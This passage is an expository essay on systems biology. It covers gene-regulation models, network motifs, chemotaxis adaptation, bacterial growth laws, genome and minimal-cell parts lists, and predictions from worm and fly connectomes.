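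A correct prediction also does not prove that the assumptions behind it are true. The derivation assumes that polymerase binds and leaves the promoter many times before it starts to make RNA. When Phillips and colleagues estimated the actual rates, they found that polymerase did not leave quickly enough for this. The formula still worked because the repressor bound and left the DNA often enough. *Reconciling kinetic and thermodynamic models of bacterial transcription* makes the more general point that several different models of the process predict the same fold-changes, so measurements of average expression cannot distinguish between them.

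Researchers are still learning why the repressor has its particular properties. It finds its operator among 4.6 million base pairs in about three and a half minutes, partly by sliding along the DNA. Biologists have suspected that a repressor that bound the operator more tightly would slide more slowly. In *LacI strikes a balance between stability and inducibility*, Yuan, Lüking and colleagues (2026) made a mutant that binds more tightly and found that its search slowed less than expected. The bigger problem was that the inducer could not easily remove it from the DNA.

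### One operon and a whole genome

Monod liked to say that what is true of *E. coli* is true of the elephant. He was right in one respect, since elephants, like all animals, control their genes largely with transcription factors. The lac repressor is also a transcription factor, and it can work in a mammal. In 2001 researchers gave mice a pigment gene containing lac operators and a repressor gene rewritten to suit mammalian cells. The repressor reduced the pigment in the animals' fur and eyes, and an inducer in their drinking water restored it.

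Animal genes rarely work like the lac operon. Their DNA is wound around proteins to form chromatin, which can make a binding site inaccessible. A bacterial promoter is usually accessible unless a repressor blocks it, whereas many animal genes stay off until other proteins open the chromatin. Much of the control comes from enhancers, stretches of DNA that bind many transcription factors and can be hundreds of thousands of base pairs from the gene they affect. One gene may have several enhancers that act in different tissues.

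Animal genes are also harder to model because their binding sites are often shorter and more numerous. The lac operator is about 21 base pairs long, and its exact sequence would be very unlikely to occur by chance in a genome of any size. Many animal transcription factors recognise only about eight base pairs. A given eight-base sequence should occur by chance about 46,000 times along one strand of a human genome of 3 billion bases, so a match is weak evidence that the protein acts there. An enhancer with ten binding sites also has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of occupied and empty sites, compared with three states in the simple lac promoter. The same physics may apply, but nobody has measured most of the energies the calculation would require.

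Phillips and colleagues searched a database and found 156 *E. coli* promoters that have one repressor site and no activator. Fifty different transcription factors control these promoters, and each promoter should follow the same equation, with its own values for R and E. Researchers have also built models of more complicated cases from known parts. *Deconstructing a multiple antibiotic resistance regulation* describes a model of the *mar* operon, which helps the bacterium resist antibiotics and has both a repressor and an activator of its own.

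For most genes, though, biologists don't know which proteins to put in the equation. In 2020 William Ireland and colleagues reported in *Deciphering the regulatory genome of Escherichia coli* that regulation was unknown for about 65% of the bacterium's promoters. They introduced a faster method, Reg-Seq, in which researchers make many mutated versions of a promoter, measure the expression each one produces, and look for positions where a mutation changes expression. Such positions probably belong to a binding site. The researchers can use that piece of DNA as bait to pull the protein that binds it out of a cell extract. Ireland and colleagues applied the method to more than 80 promoters about which nothing had been known.

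Five years later, Röschinger, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Environment-Dependent Regulatory Landscape of the E. coli Genome*, put the share of genes with no described regulation at roughly 60%. The earlier figure counts promoters rather than genes, so the difference between the two doesn't measure progress. About 35% of genes also have no well-established function. Röschinger and colleagues studied 104 of the bacterium's roughly 4,500 genes, or about 2%. They used 39 growth conditions because a transcription factor may act only when the cell meets a particular sugar, antibiotic or other stress. They hope to extend the method to thousands of genes at a time, but working out which protein binds each site was still difficult, even with several techniques.

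## Network motifs, robustness and design principles

By the late 1990s biologists had worked out the lac operon and many other small systems, and new instruments were producing wiring diagrams of whole cells. Some researchers hoped that these diagrams would follow general rules, so that nobody would have to study every gene separately. In 1999 Leland Hartwell, John Hopfield, Stanislas Leibler and Andrew Murray, two biologists and two physicists, argued in *Nature* that cells consist largely of modules, groups of molecules that together carry out one function and are partly separate from the rest of the cell. The four expected biologists to learn from engineers, who also build complicated devices from simpler parts. Hiroaki Kitano's 2002 overview of systems biology in *Science* listed discovering design principles among the field's goals. A design principle is a general reason why an arrangement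 of parts suits a particular job, even though evolution produced the arrangement.

Kitano also emphasised robustness, the persistence of a system's behaviour when its parameters or parts change. *Cell biology* (2007), a review, notes that modularity and robustness had proved hard to define rigorously, and that a system is robust only in a particular respect and to a particular change. An organism might do without robustness by controlling the important quantities very precisely.

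### Counting wiring patterns

Uri Alon, who trained as a physicist, and his colleagues at the Weizmann Institute in Israel looked for the building blocks of networks by counting small wiring patterns. In a diagram of a gene regulatory network, an arrow from gene X to gene Y means that X encodes a transcription factor that regulates Y. *Network motifs in the transcriptional regulation network of Escherichia coli* (Shen-Orr, Milo and colleagues, 2002) introduced the term "network motif" for a pattern that occurs more often in a network than in randomised versions of it. *Network Motifs* (Milo and colleagues, 2002) then applied the method to yeast, the nervous system of a worm, food webs, electronic circuits and web pages.

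Their *E. coli* network had 424 points and 519 arrows. The feed-forward loop, in which X regulates Y and both regulate Z, occurred 40 times. Scattering the 519 arrows completely at random would produce about (519/424)³ such loops on average, or just under two. That baseline is too low, though, because a few transcription factors regulate many genes while most genes regulate none, and this unevenness creates some loops by itself.

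Milo and colleagues therefore kept the number of arrows entering and leaving each point the same. Biocircuits' *Analysis of feedforward loops*, from a Caltech course, compares the procedure to cutting every arrow in half and tying each tail to a randomly chosen head. A thousand networks randomised in this way had an average of 7 feed-forward loops, with a standard deviation of 3. The excess is usually given as a Z score:

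Z = (number found − average in randomised networks) / standard deviation

| Network | Feed-forward loops found | Average when randomised | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* genes | 40 | 7 | 10 |
| Yeast genes | 70 | 11 | 14 |
| Worm neurons | 125 | 90 | 3.7 |
| One electronic circuit | 424 | 2 | 285 |

Arrows can connect three points in 13 patterns, and only the feed-forward loop was a motif in both gene networks. Among the 199 patterns of four points, the only motif the gene networks shared was the bi-fan, in which two transcription factors both regulate the same two genes. Food webs had different motifs, and feed-forward loops were rarer in them than chance would predict. Milo and colleagues suggested that gene networks, nervous systems and some electronic circuits share motifs because they all process information, whereas food webs carry energy.

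### What a feed-forward loop does

Counting patterns does not show what they do, so Alon's group also modelled their behaviour. Suppose that X activates Y, that X and Y both activate Z, and that the cell makes Z only when both are active. Biologists call this loop coherent, because the direct and indirect effects of X on Z have the same sign. When a signal activates X, the cell starts making Y, but it cannot make Z until Y reaches some threshold K. If Y is a stable protein, only growth dilutes it, and in a cell that doubles every T minutes its level rises as

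Y(t) = Y_max (1 − 2^(−t/T))

Setting this equal to K gives the delay before the cell starts making Z:

delay = T log₂ [1 / (1 − K/Y_max)]

With a doubling time of 30 minutes and a threshold at half the maximum, the delay is 30 minutes. When the signal stops, X becomes inactive at once, and the cell stops making Z without delay, although it still has plenty of Y.

| Length of signal | Level of Y when it ends | Time spent making Z |
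|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 21% of maximum | None |
| 30 minutes | 50% | None |
| 60 minutes | 75% | 30 minutes |
| 120 minutes | 94% | 90 minutes |

The loop therefore filters out brief signals but responds quickly when a long one ends. Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon (2003), in *The coherent feedforward loop serves as a sign-sensitive delay element*, tested this on the genes that *E. coli* uses to digest the sugar arabinose. In this loop, X is the activator CRP and Y is the transcription factor AraC. They added or removed cyclic AMP, which activates CRP, and tracked gene expression with a fluorescent protein. For comparison, they used the lac operon, which CRP activates without a feed-forward loop. The arabinose genes took about 20 minutes longer than the lac operon to respond when cyclic AMP was added, but they switched off without an extra delay when it was removed. Natural pulses of cyclic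 AMP, which occur when the bacteria move between growth conditions, last about as long as this delay.

If either X or Y is enough to switch Z on, the delay comes when the signal ends instead of when it starts. *E. coli* uses a loop of roughly this kind to build its flagella, the rotating filaments it swims with, and continues to express the flagellar genes for about an hour after the signal stops. If Y represses Z instead of activating it, the cell can begin making Z very fast and then slow down as Y builds up. This incoherent loop makes the bacterium's galactose genes respond about three times faster than they would under simple regulation. When researchers mutated the site where the repressor binds, the extra speed disappeared, which is good evidence that the wiring caused it.

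Each of the three arrows in a feed-forward loop can activate or repress, so there are eight kinds of loop. Biocircuits reproduces data in which the coherent loop with three activating arrows and the incoherent loop just described together make up about 84% of feed-forward loops in *E. coli* and 66% in yeast.

### Objections to motifs

Yael Artzy-Randrup and colleagues objected in 2004 that Milo and colleagues' randomised networks were the wrong comparison because they ignored distance. Neurons connect mostly to nearby neurons, and neighbours of the same neuron are likely to be near each other too, which produces many triangles even if no triangle has a function. The objection is strongest for the worm, where the excess of feedforward loops was smallest, but distance alone cannot explain everything even there. If three neurons are connected by one-way links in random directions, two of the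 eight possible arrangements are feedback loops, in which X acts on Y, Y on Z and Z on X. Distance should therefore make feedback loops more common than expected by chance too, but Milo and colleagues did not find them to be a motif in the worm.

Later researchers tried other comparisons. Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006) report in *Network motifs* that the bi-fan was the most prevalent motif in *E. coli* and yeast when the comparison accounted for spatial separation. *Testing biological network motif significance with exponential random graph models* (2021) used a statistical model that includes several features of a network together, and confirmed the excess of feed-forward loops in both organisms. That finding looks secure, but the ranking of motifs depends on the comparison.

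Ingram and colleagues raised the more damaging objection that a motif's wiring does not determine its function. They modelled the bi-fan with about 30 equations, using rates based on experiments, and compared five variants, most of them drawn from examples in yeast. One passed its two inputs straight through to its two outputs. Another produced one of its outputs only when both inputs were on, and a third, with the same pattern of activating arrows, needed only one input. Ingram and colleagues concluded that biologists need rates or measurements over time as well as the diagram. The arabinose and flagellar loops support this conclusion, since both consist entirely of activators but delay opposite responses.

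Ahnert and Fink (2016), in *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, treated genes as either on or off and examined all 104 distinct three-gene motifs. They found that a motif's wiring does constrain how complex its behaviour can be and how varied its repeating cycles are, although it does not strongly determine which genes will be on. This supports a link between form and function, but with function defined more abstractly. A biologist who wants to know what a particular loop does for a cell still has to find out whether its arrows activate or repress, how the inputs combine and roughly how fast everything happens.

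Motifs may not be separate units either. In yeast, *Evolutionary Models for Formation of Network Motifs and Modularity* found that 68% of bi-fans belonged to 442 larger arrays, in which two transcription factors share many target genes. Two factors that share 20 targets form 190 bi-fans, one for each pair of targets, so a single array can add many bi-fans to the count.

Biologists have often taken the frequency of a motif as evidence that natural selection favoured it, as *On the origin of distribution patterns of motifs in biological networks* notes. The geneticist Michael Lynch argued in 2007 that common patterns may arise without being useful, because mutations constantly create and destroy binding sites and chance can spread the results through a population. Milo and colleagues had pointed out that feed-forward loops occur in unrelated sets of genes, which makes it unlikely that they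 are all copies of one ancestral loop. But mutation could still produce unrelated loops repeatedly. Camas and Poyatos looked for a position between selection and chance, and found that a transcription factor's tendency to form feed-forward loops in *E. coli* depends on how many genes it regulates. An experiment showing that a loop filters out brief signals today cannot establish that the loop evolved for that reason.

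### Are cellular networks scale-free?

Some physicists made a more ambitious claim about whole networks. In 1999 Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert proposed that many networks are scale-free, and they and their colleagues soon extended the idea to the chemistry of cells. In a scale-free network, the fraction of points with *k* connections follows a power law:

p(k) ∝ k^(−γ)

where γ is often between 2 and 3. If γ is 2.5, points with 20 connections are about a sixth as common as points with 10, and points with 200 are about a sixth as common as points with 100. Barabási and Albert explained the pattern by supposing that networks grow and that new points tend to connect to points that already have many connections. If they were right, cells, the internet and human societies would share a law and perhaps a cause.

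Anna Broido and Aaron Clauset tested the claim on nearly 1,000 data sets. In *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018) they reported that 43% showed no evidence of scale-free structure, direct or indirect, and that strong evidence was rare. They found somewhat stronger evidence in some biological and technological networks. Ivan Voitalov and colleagues replied that scale-free networks are common if the power law has to hold only for points with many connections. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) argues that standard tests wrongly reject the law because real networks are finite. It reports that in random samples of different sizes from each network, the distribution of connections often changed with sample size as the theory of critical phenomena in physics predicts.

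The dispute is hard to settle for gene networks because they have so few highly connected genes. If a network of 424 genes followed a power law with γ = 2.5, only about seven genes would have ten or more connections, and probably none would have a hundred. Several other curves would fit such data about equally well. Even a clear power law would reveal little about how a cell works, since different processes can produce the same distribution, and the distribution does not show which gene regulates which.

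### Exact adaptation in bacteria

Research on how *E. coli* swims toward food, a behaviour called chemotaxis, produced a design principle with much better support. The bacterium swims in runs of about a second, separated by brief tumbles that point it in a new random direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of an attractant, such as an amino acid, rises along its path, so it tends to keep swimming toward the attractant. It relies on changes along its path because it is too small to compare concentrations at its two ends. If the concentration then stays at the higher level, the tumbling rate returns to where it was. This adaptation lets the bacterium detect gradients at background concentrations that differ by a factor of 100,000.

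The tumbling rate depends on how many receptors on the cell's surface are active. Attractant quickly makes receptors less active. Over the next few minutes, an enzyme called CheR makes them more active again by attaching chemical tags called methyl groups. Another enzyme, CheB, removes these tags. For exact adaptation, the change in methylation has to cancel the effect of the attractant at every concentration. Earlier theorists had assumed that the enzymes' properties were finely tuned to achieve this. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, showed that the network's structure could guarantee exact adaptation without fine-tuning.

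They assumed that CheR always works at its maximum rate, V_R, and that CheB acts only on active receptors. In the simplest version, let *M* be the number of methylated receptors and *A* the number of active ones. Then

dM/dt = V_R − V_B A / (K + A)

where V_B is the maximum rate of CheB and K is the value of A at which CheB works at half that rate. At a steady state the two terms are equal, which gives

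A* = K V_R / (V_B − V_R)

provided that V_B is larger than V_R. The concentration of attractant does not appear in this formula. More attractant means that the cell needs more methylated receptors to reach A*, but A* itself stays the same. If CheB also removed methyl groups from inactive receptors, the equation would include the number of inactive receptors, which does depend on the attractant, and the cell would need fine tuning after all.

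The parameters still affect the steady state. If V_B is three times V_R, A* is K/2. A cell with 50% more CheR has an A* of K, so it tumbles more often, but its tumbling rate still returns to its own normal value after each change in the attractant. Barkai and Leibler also simulated a more detailed model with thousands of parameter sets. When they randomly doubled or halved every parameter, more than 80% of the systems stayed within 15% of perfect adaptation. The adaptation time varied widely.

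Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, recognised a standard method from engineering in this model. Near the steady state the equation is approximately dM/dt = c(A* − A), where c is a constant, so

M(t) = M(0) + c ∫ (A* − A) dt

Methylation therefore adds up the error over time. A heater whose output is proportional to how far a room is below its target temperature will settle slightly below the target, because it produces no heat when the error is zero. An integral controller keeps raising the output until the room reaches the target. Yi and colleagues argued that any system with robust, perfect adaptation must contain integral control in some form. This is a stronger claim than Barkai and Leibler's, because it applies to systems nobody has studied yet. *Complete characterization of robust perfect adaptation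 in biochemical reaction networks* (2023) developed the idea into general conditions on networks of chemical reactions.

Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999), in *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis*, tested the model with bacteria in which they could control the amount of CheR. They watched the cells under a microscope before and after adding a large dose of attractant. Biocircuits' *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway* gives the range of CheR as about a hundredfold, and reproduces these measurements from part of it:

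| CheR, relative to normal | Precision of adaptation (1 is exact) | Adaptation time (minutes) | Tumbles per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.13 | 22 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 | 1.16 | 13 | 0.35 |
| 1.2 | 0.82 | 9 | 0.40 |
| 3.3 | 0.99 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 5.7 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.65 |

The adaptation time changed more than twentyfold and the tumbling rate more than threefold, but the precision stayed near 1 with no clear trend. Barkai and Leibler had predicted that the adaptation time and tumbling rate would vary while the precision held steady.

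The model also helps to explain the limits of exact adaptation. *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* (Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues, 2014) found that adaptation became less precise as the concentration of attractant increased. Each receptor has only a few places for methyl groups, and as these fill up CheR can no longer work at a constant rate, which breaks one of the model's assumptions. In simulations, moderate imprecision hardly slowed bacteria moving towards food, although it spread them out more around the place where the food was most concentrated. Adaptation was especially poor for the amino acids serine and cysteine, at concentrations that also slow the bacterium's growth, so this imprecision may be useful.

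*Phenotypic diversity and temporal variability in a bacterial signaling network* reports that the precision of adaptation to a large stimulus also varied between individual cells, with a standard deviation of 40% of the mean, perhaps because cells have different proportions of two kinds of receptor. The model's equations do not follow directly from the standard law for the rates of simple chemical reactions, but *The adaptation property in non-equilibrium chemical systems* (2025) outlines how to derive a linear version by assuming that some reactions are much faster than others.

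### Bacterial growth laws

The strongest general results from this kind of research concern how fast bacteria grow. On richer food, *E. coli* grows faster and devotes a larger share of its protein to ribosomes, and this share rises linearly with growth rate. Budding yeast shows the same pattern, although its cells are far more complex. According to *Principles of cellular resource allocation revealed by condition-dependent proteome profiling*, ribosomal proteins make up about 8% of all protein in the slowest-growing yeast cells and about 30% in fast-growing ones, whatever the food.

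*Gene expression in growing cells* explains the line by pointing out that ribosomes make all the cell's protein, including the protein in new ribosomes. Let λ be the growth rate, R the ribosomes' share of total protein, and k the amount of protein that a unit of ribosomal protein makes per hour. In steady growth, the cell must make new protein at the rate λ for each unit it already has, so

λ = kR, or R = λ/k

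An *E. coli* ribosome contains about 7,300 amino acids and can add about 17 per second to a growing protein, so it takes about seven minutes to make as much protein as it contains. A cell therefore needs about 8% of its protein in working ribosomes to double every 60 minutes, about 16% to double every 30 minutes, and about 24% to double every 20 minutes. The calculation leaves out which genes the cell is using and how it regulates them.

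Matthew Scott, Terence Hwa and colleagues extended this argument in 2010. They divided the cell's protein into three parts: ribosomes and associated proteins (R), enzymes that supply them with materials and energy (P), and everything else (Q), which they took to be a fixed share. The three shares add up to 1. Measurements show that some ribosomal protein, R₀, remains even when growth is extrapolated to zero, so R = R₀ + λ/k. If n measures how much growth a unit of P supports on a particular food, then P = λ/n. Adding the shares and solving for λ gives

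λ = (1 − Q − R₀) / (1/k + 1/n)

Better food increases n, so the cell needs less P for a given growth rate and can make more ribosomes. The model also explains what happens when an antibiotic slows the ribosomes. The food stays the same, so n does too. Because R = 1 − Q − λ/n, the ribosomes' share now rises as growth slows, also in a straight line. Experiments show this reversal too.

Scott, Hwa and colleagues also tested what the model predicts when a cell has to make a useless protein. If that protein takes up a share U of the cell's total protein, the numerator becomes 1 − Q − R₀ − U. They had estimated 1 − Q − R₀ at about 0.48 from measurements of ribosomes, so a useless protein that takes up 12% of the total should slow growth by a quarter. They made *E. coli* produce large amounts of β-galactosidase, the enzyme from the lac operon, when it had no use for it, and growth slowed roughly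 as predicted. Engineers who use bacteria to manufacture proteins can use this result to estimate how much the extra production will slow growth.

The basic argument does not explain how a cell arrives at the right share of ribosomes, as *A bacterial size law revealed by a coarse-grained model of cell physiology* points out. In *Emergence of robust growth laws from optimal regulation of ribosome synthesis*, Scott, Klumpp and colleagues (2014) proposed that the supply of amino acids controls ribosome production. When amino acids are plentiful, the cell builds more ribosomes, which use up more amino acids. In their model, this brings the cell close to its fastest possible growth on any food, and the straight lines then follow without fine tuning.

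The laws are least accurate when cells grow slowly. Meghrazi and Otto (2026), in *Bridging energy and proteome allocation models allows prediction of the resource cost*, explain that slow-growing bacteria have more ribosomes than the straight line predicts. The simple derivation also assumes that ribosomes work at a constant speed, but their speed falls to about half its maximum as growth approaches zero. If only the speed changed, the whole relationship would be visibly curved. Researchers have suggested that some ribosomes are inactive and that cells break down some of the protein they make, which matters more when growth is slow.

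Most of these experiments changed the growth rate by changing the food, which also changes the cell's metabolism. *Gene Expression Depends on the Interplay Among Growth, Resource Biogenesis* (2025) separated the two by growing *E. coli* at three rates on the same sugar. It used a chemostat, a vessel in which the rate of inflow sets how fast the bacteria grow. It found that gene expression depends on the quality of the food and the production of cellular machinery as well as on growth, so the growth rate alone is not enough to predict how much of a given protein a cell will make.

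Meghrazi and Otto's own model, published in October 2026, lets the speed of the machinery vary and covers all large molecules, not only proteins. It also includes the energy cells need to stay alive and the materials they recover from broken-down molecules. It predicts that on better food, building new structures puts a bacterium at a greater disadvantage, while spending energy puts it at a smaller one. When no antibiotic is present, richer food should therefore increase the disadvantage of a resistant strain that makes a protein to destroy the drug, and reduce the disadvantage of one that resists by running its pumps faster.

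## Complete parts lists without prediction

The bacterial growth laws work because they leave out nearly all of a cell's parts. Other biologists instead tried to list every part of a genome, a cell or a nervous system, hoping that a complete list would help them predict how the whole behaves.

### The human genome

The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003. According to Salzberg's *Open questions* (2018), its main goals were to sequence human DNA and to find "the location of the estimated 100,000 human genes". When US President Bill Clinton announced a first draft in June 2000, he said it would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention, and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases". In a 1999 lecture, Francis Collins, who led the American part of the project, described how he expected medicine to work in 2010. His imaginary patient, a young smoker, learns from genetic tests that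 his risk of lung cancer is six times the average.

The number of genes turned out to be much smaller than expected. *CHESS*, a catalogue of human genes published in 2018, gives the main estimates:

| Year | Estimated number of human protein-coding genes |
|---|---|
| 1990s | Mostly 50,000 to 100,000 |
| 2001 | 31,000 in one paper; 26,588 in another, plus about 12,000 with weak evidence |
| 2004 | 24,000 |
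| 2007 | 20,500 |
| 2014 | 19,000 |

The list is still not final. In *The state of the human coding gene catalogues*, Maquedano, Cerdán-Vélez and Tress (2025) compared the three main catalogues, which together list 21,871 protein-coding genes, and found that they disagree about whether 2,603 of these, almost one in eight, encode proteins. Curators have changed their minds more than once about some of these genes, according to *More than 2,500 coding genes in the human reference gene set*. The sequence itself was incomplete until 2022, when researchers read the last 8% or so.

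Biologists also do not know what many of the genes do. In 2023 João Rocha, Sean Munro and colleagues chose 260 fruit fly genes of unknown function that also exist in humans, and reduced the expression of each one in flies. Some of the flies died, and others had problems with fertility, movement or resistance to stress.

The medical predictions depended on genetic variants, the places where people's DNA differs. Most variants have very little effect on their own. In 2022 Loïc Yengo and colleagues reported on the DNA of 5.4 million people, in which they had found 12,111 common variants associated with height. Together these explained about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, and only 10 to 20% among people of other ancestries. If each copy of a variant adds *b* to a person's height, and a fraction *p* of all copies of that piece of DNA carry the variant, it contributes

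variance = 2p(1 − p)b²

Together, the 12,111 variants explain 40% of the total variance in height, so each explains about 0.003% on average. If a variant that explains this much has a frequency of one half, and the standard deviation of height is 6.5 centimetres, each copy of the variant changes height by about half a millimetre.

Common diseases follow a similar pattern. One of the strongest common variants for type 2 diabetes, in the gene TCF7L2, raises the odds of the disease by about 40% per copy. One copy would raise a 10% risk to about 13%. A few rare mutations do predict disease well. A woman with a harmful mutation in the gene BRCA1 has roughly a 70% chance of breast cancer by age 80, compared with about 12% for women in general. But geneticists identified BRCA1 in 1994 by studying families with many cases, years before they had the full genome sequence. The sequence has since made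 it much faster to find mutations of this kind.

Common variants are hard to interpret partly because around 90% of those associated with disease lie outside the DNA that encodes proteins. Many probably affect when and where a cell uses a gene, which biologists still cannot read from the DNA sequence the way they can read a protein's amino acids. They are better at predicting the effects of variants that change an amino acid. In 2023 Google DeepMind's AlphaMissense, a neural network based on AlphaFold, classified 89% of the 71 million possible such changes as likely harmful or likely harmless. But a doctor cannot tell from a "likely harmful" label which disease a patient will get or how severe it will be.

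### The minimal cell

Biologists at the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI) tried to make a parts list short enough to understand. They started with a synthetic version of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that infects goats, which had 901 genes. They disabled genes by inserting DNA at random to find which ones the cell needed to grow at a reasonable speed, and kept those. Some pairs of genes do the same job, so the cell can lose either gene but not both, and the biologists had to keep one from each pair. In 2016 they published the result, JCVI-syn3.0, which has 473 genes. It doubles about every three hours, compared with one hour for the natural bacterium.

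*Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* reports that the biologists could not give a specific function to 149 of the 473 genes, and could not even name a broad category for 79 of those. Since they had removed nearly every gene the cell could do without, most of these genes probably do something important.

The cells also had irregular shapes. Putting back 19 genes produced a successor, JCVI-syn3A, which looks and divides much more normally. Seven of the 19 were necessary for this, and four of those encode membrane proteins whose function nobody knew. Of syn3A's 452 protein-coding genes, 212 help the cell copy, read or maintain its genetic information, according to *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell*.

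By January 2022, JCVI counted 92 genes of unknown function among syn3A's 493. In *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) estimated that about 15% of the genes in the original syn3.0 were unexplained. They compared the sequences and AlphaFold-predicted shapes of the 56 least understood proteins with those of known proteins, and found informative similarities for 16.

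A similarity suggests what to test, but it does not establish what the protein does in this cell. One of the 16 resembles proteins that carry sugars or the building blocks of DNA through membranes, but Mushegian and colleagues could not determine which it carries. Another resembles a bacterial toxin but differs at all four amino acids the toxin needs to work, yet the cell dies without the gene. A gene can look essential because disabling it also disrupts its neighbours, but Mushegian and colleagues found no sign of that here.

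Despite these gaps, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, simulated the whole syn3A cell from birth to division, including its metabolism, gene expression, growth and chromosome copying. The simulated cells' average division time was within two minutes of the real cell's 105 minutes, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*. The model also reproduced measurements of how long messenger RNA lasts and how many ribosomes a cell contains. Each run took about six days of computing.

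The simulation also predicts how much daughter cells differ. ScienceBlog's *Scientists Simulate an Entire Living Cell Growing and Dividing in 4D* reports that each molecule ended up in one daughter or the other more or less at random. So if a cell has *n* copies of a protein, each daughter gets *n*/2 on average, with a standard deviation of √*n*/2. With 100 copies, each daughter gets 50, give or take 5. With four copies, one daughter gets none in one out of eight divisions.

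These results are weaker evidence of understanding than they may appear, because the researchers repeatedly used experiments to refine the model as well as to test it. For example, they used imaging data to constrain how the simulated cell grew. Nobody knows how syn3A separates its two chromosomes, so the model pushes them apart with an artificial force. The model also produces too little of some large proteins, because it does not let several ribosomes translate one messenger RNA at once.

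The model includes the expression of all 493 genes, but it cannot include the activity of a protein whose function nobody knows. Deleting the gene for such a protein should therefore make little difference to the simulated cell, even if it would kill the real one. The simulation matches the normal cell well but cannot predict the effect of every change to it.

### The worm's wiring diagram

The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* (*C. elegans*) is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White, Eileen Southgate, Nichol Thomson and Sydney Brenner published a map of the connections between them, the first connectome of a whole animal. They cut worms into thousands of very thin slices, photographed the slices with an electron microscope and traced the neurons from slice to slice. The map shows both chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that acts on another,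 and gap junctions, through which electrical current passes directly. Some connections in the nerve cord were still missing when *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* appeared in 2011.

A connectome leaves out much of what determines a nervous system's behaviour. It does not directly show whether one neuron excites or inhibits another. Biologists can often guess this from the genes the neurons express, but many neurons release more than one substance. The worm neuron AFD, for example, has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with glutamate, but excites it overall because it also releases a neuropeptide, a small protein-like signal. The number of synapses gives only a rough idea of a connection's strength, and connections change with experience and with the animal's state. The map does not show how quickly each neuron responds or how its past activity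 affects it. It also misses neuropeptides and other substances that travel outside synapses, drifting through the surrounding fluid to neurons that may have no direct connection to the sender.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues measured how signals spread between neurons. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light and glow more brightly when active. They stimulated a single neuron every 30 seconds while recording the others. Across 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, stimulating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second. The true share is probably higher, because the statistical test was strict and many pairs gave unclear results.

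A signal can reach a neuron through several others, so comparing the responses with direct connections alone would be unfair to the connectome. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network, taking the strength of each connection from the number of synapses and its sign from gene expression. They measured how well the simulation predicted the responses with

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

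A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the average response for every pair scores 0. The simulation scored below 0, so it did worse than predicting the average. Its predictions still contained some information, because the pairs it predicted would respond strongly did tend to respond more.

The simulation might have failed because of its other assumptions, such as how quickly neurons respond. Randi and colleagues then fitted the strengths and signs of the connections to the measurements, allowing only connections in the wiring diagram. The fit improved but was still poor. They also found discrepancies that don't depend on a simulation. Many pairs of neurons with a direct connection showed no response, and a neuron called RID affected several neurons to which it has only weak, indirect connections.

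RID releases neuropeptides, and the neurons that responded have receptors for them. In mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally, these neurons responded more weakly or not at all. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons in which the signal appeared to travel entirely outside synapses, often within seconds. The wiring diagram predicted responses somewhat better in the mutants than in normal worms, as expected if the diagram omits this kind of signal.

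The measured map predicted which neurons are active together when nobody stimulates them better than the wiring diagram did. It worked best when the researchers fed activity into just six neurons, chosen because they gave the best match. The engineered worms were unusually sluggish, and Randi and colleagues held them still during recordings, so their signals may have differed from those in a healthy, moving worm.

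Modellers cannot yet fully predict the activity of the worm's neurons from its wiring. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) focuses on neurons that control forward and backward movement, and compares its model with Randi's measurements. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) uses a computer model based on the wiring to divide the worm's neurons into groups. These groups differ from those other researchers found in Randi's map, and the model still leaves out signals that travel outside synapses.

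### Fly models that made correct predictions

The fruit fly has a far larger brain than the worm, but models based on its wiring have done better. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used a connectome with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They treated every neuron as the same simple device, with a voltage *v* that obeys

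T dv/dt = g − (v − v₀)

Here v₀ is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts (mV), T is 20 milliseconds, and *g* is the input from other neurons. When a neuron fires, it adds 0.275 mV to *g* in the receiving neuron for each synapse between them, or subtracts it if the connection is inhibitory. The input fades within several milliseconds. If *v* reaches −45 mV, the receiving neuron fires and its voltage resets. Because the input fades so quickly, a resting neuron needs signals through about 160 excitatory synapses at once to fire.

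The wiring diagram does not supply all of this. Shiu and colleagues took the voltages and response times from earlier work on flies. They got the sign of each connection from software that predicts which chemical a neuron releases. They assumed a connection's strength is proportional to its number of synapses, and that no neuron fires until something stimulates it. The only value they adjusted themselves was the 0.275 mV.

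Shiu and colleagues first tested the model on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. In every simulation, stimulating the model's sugar-sensing neurons activated the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis. When they shuffled the connection strengths, this happened in only one of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

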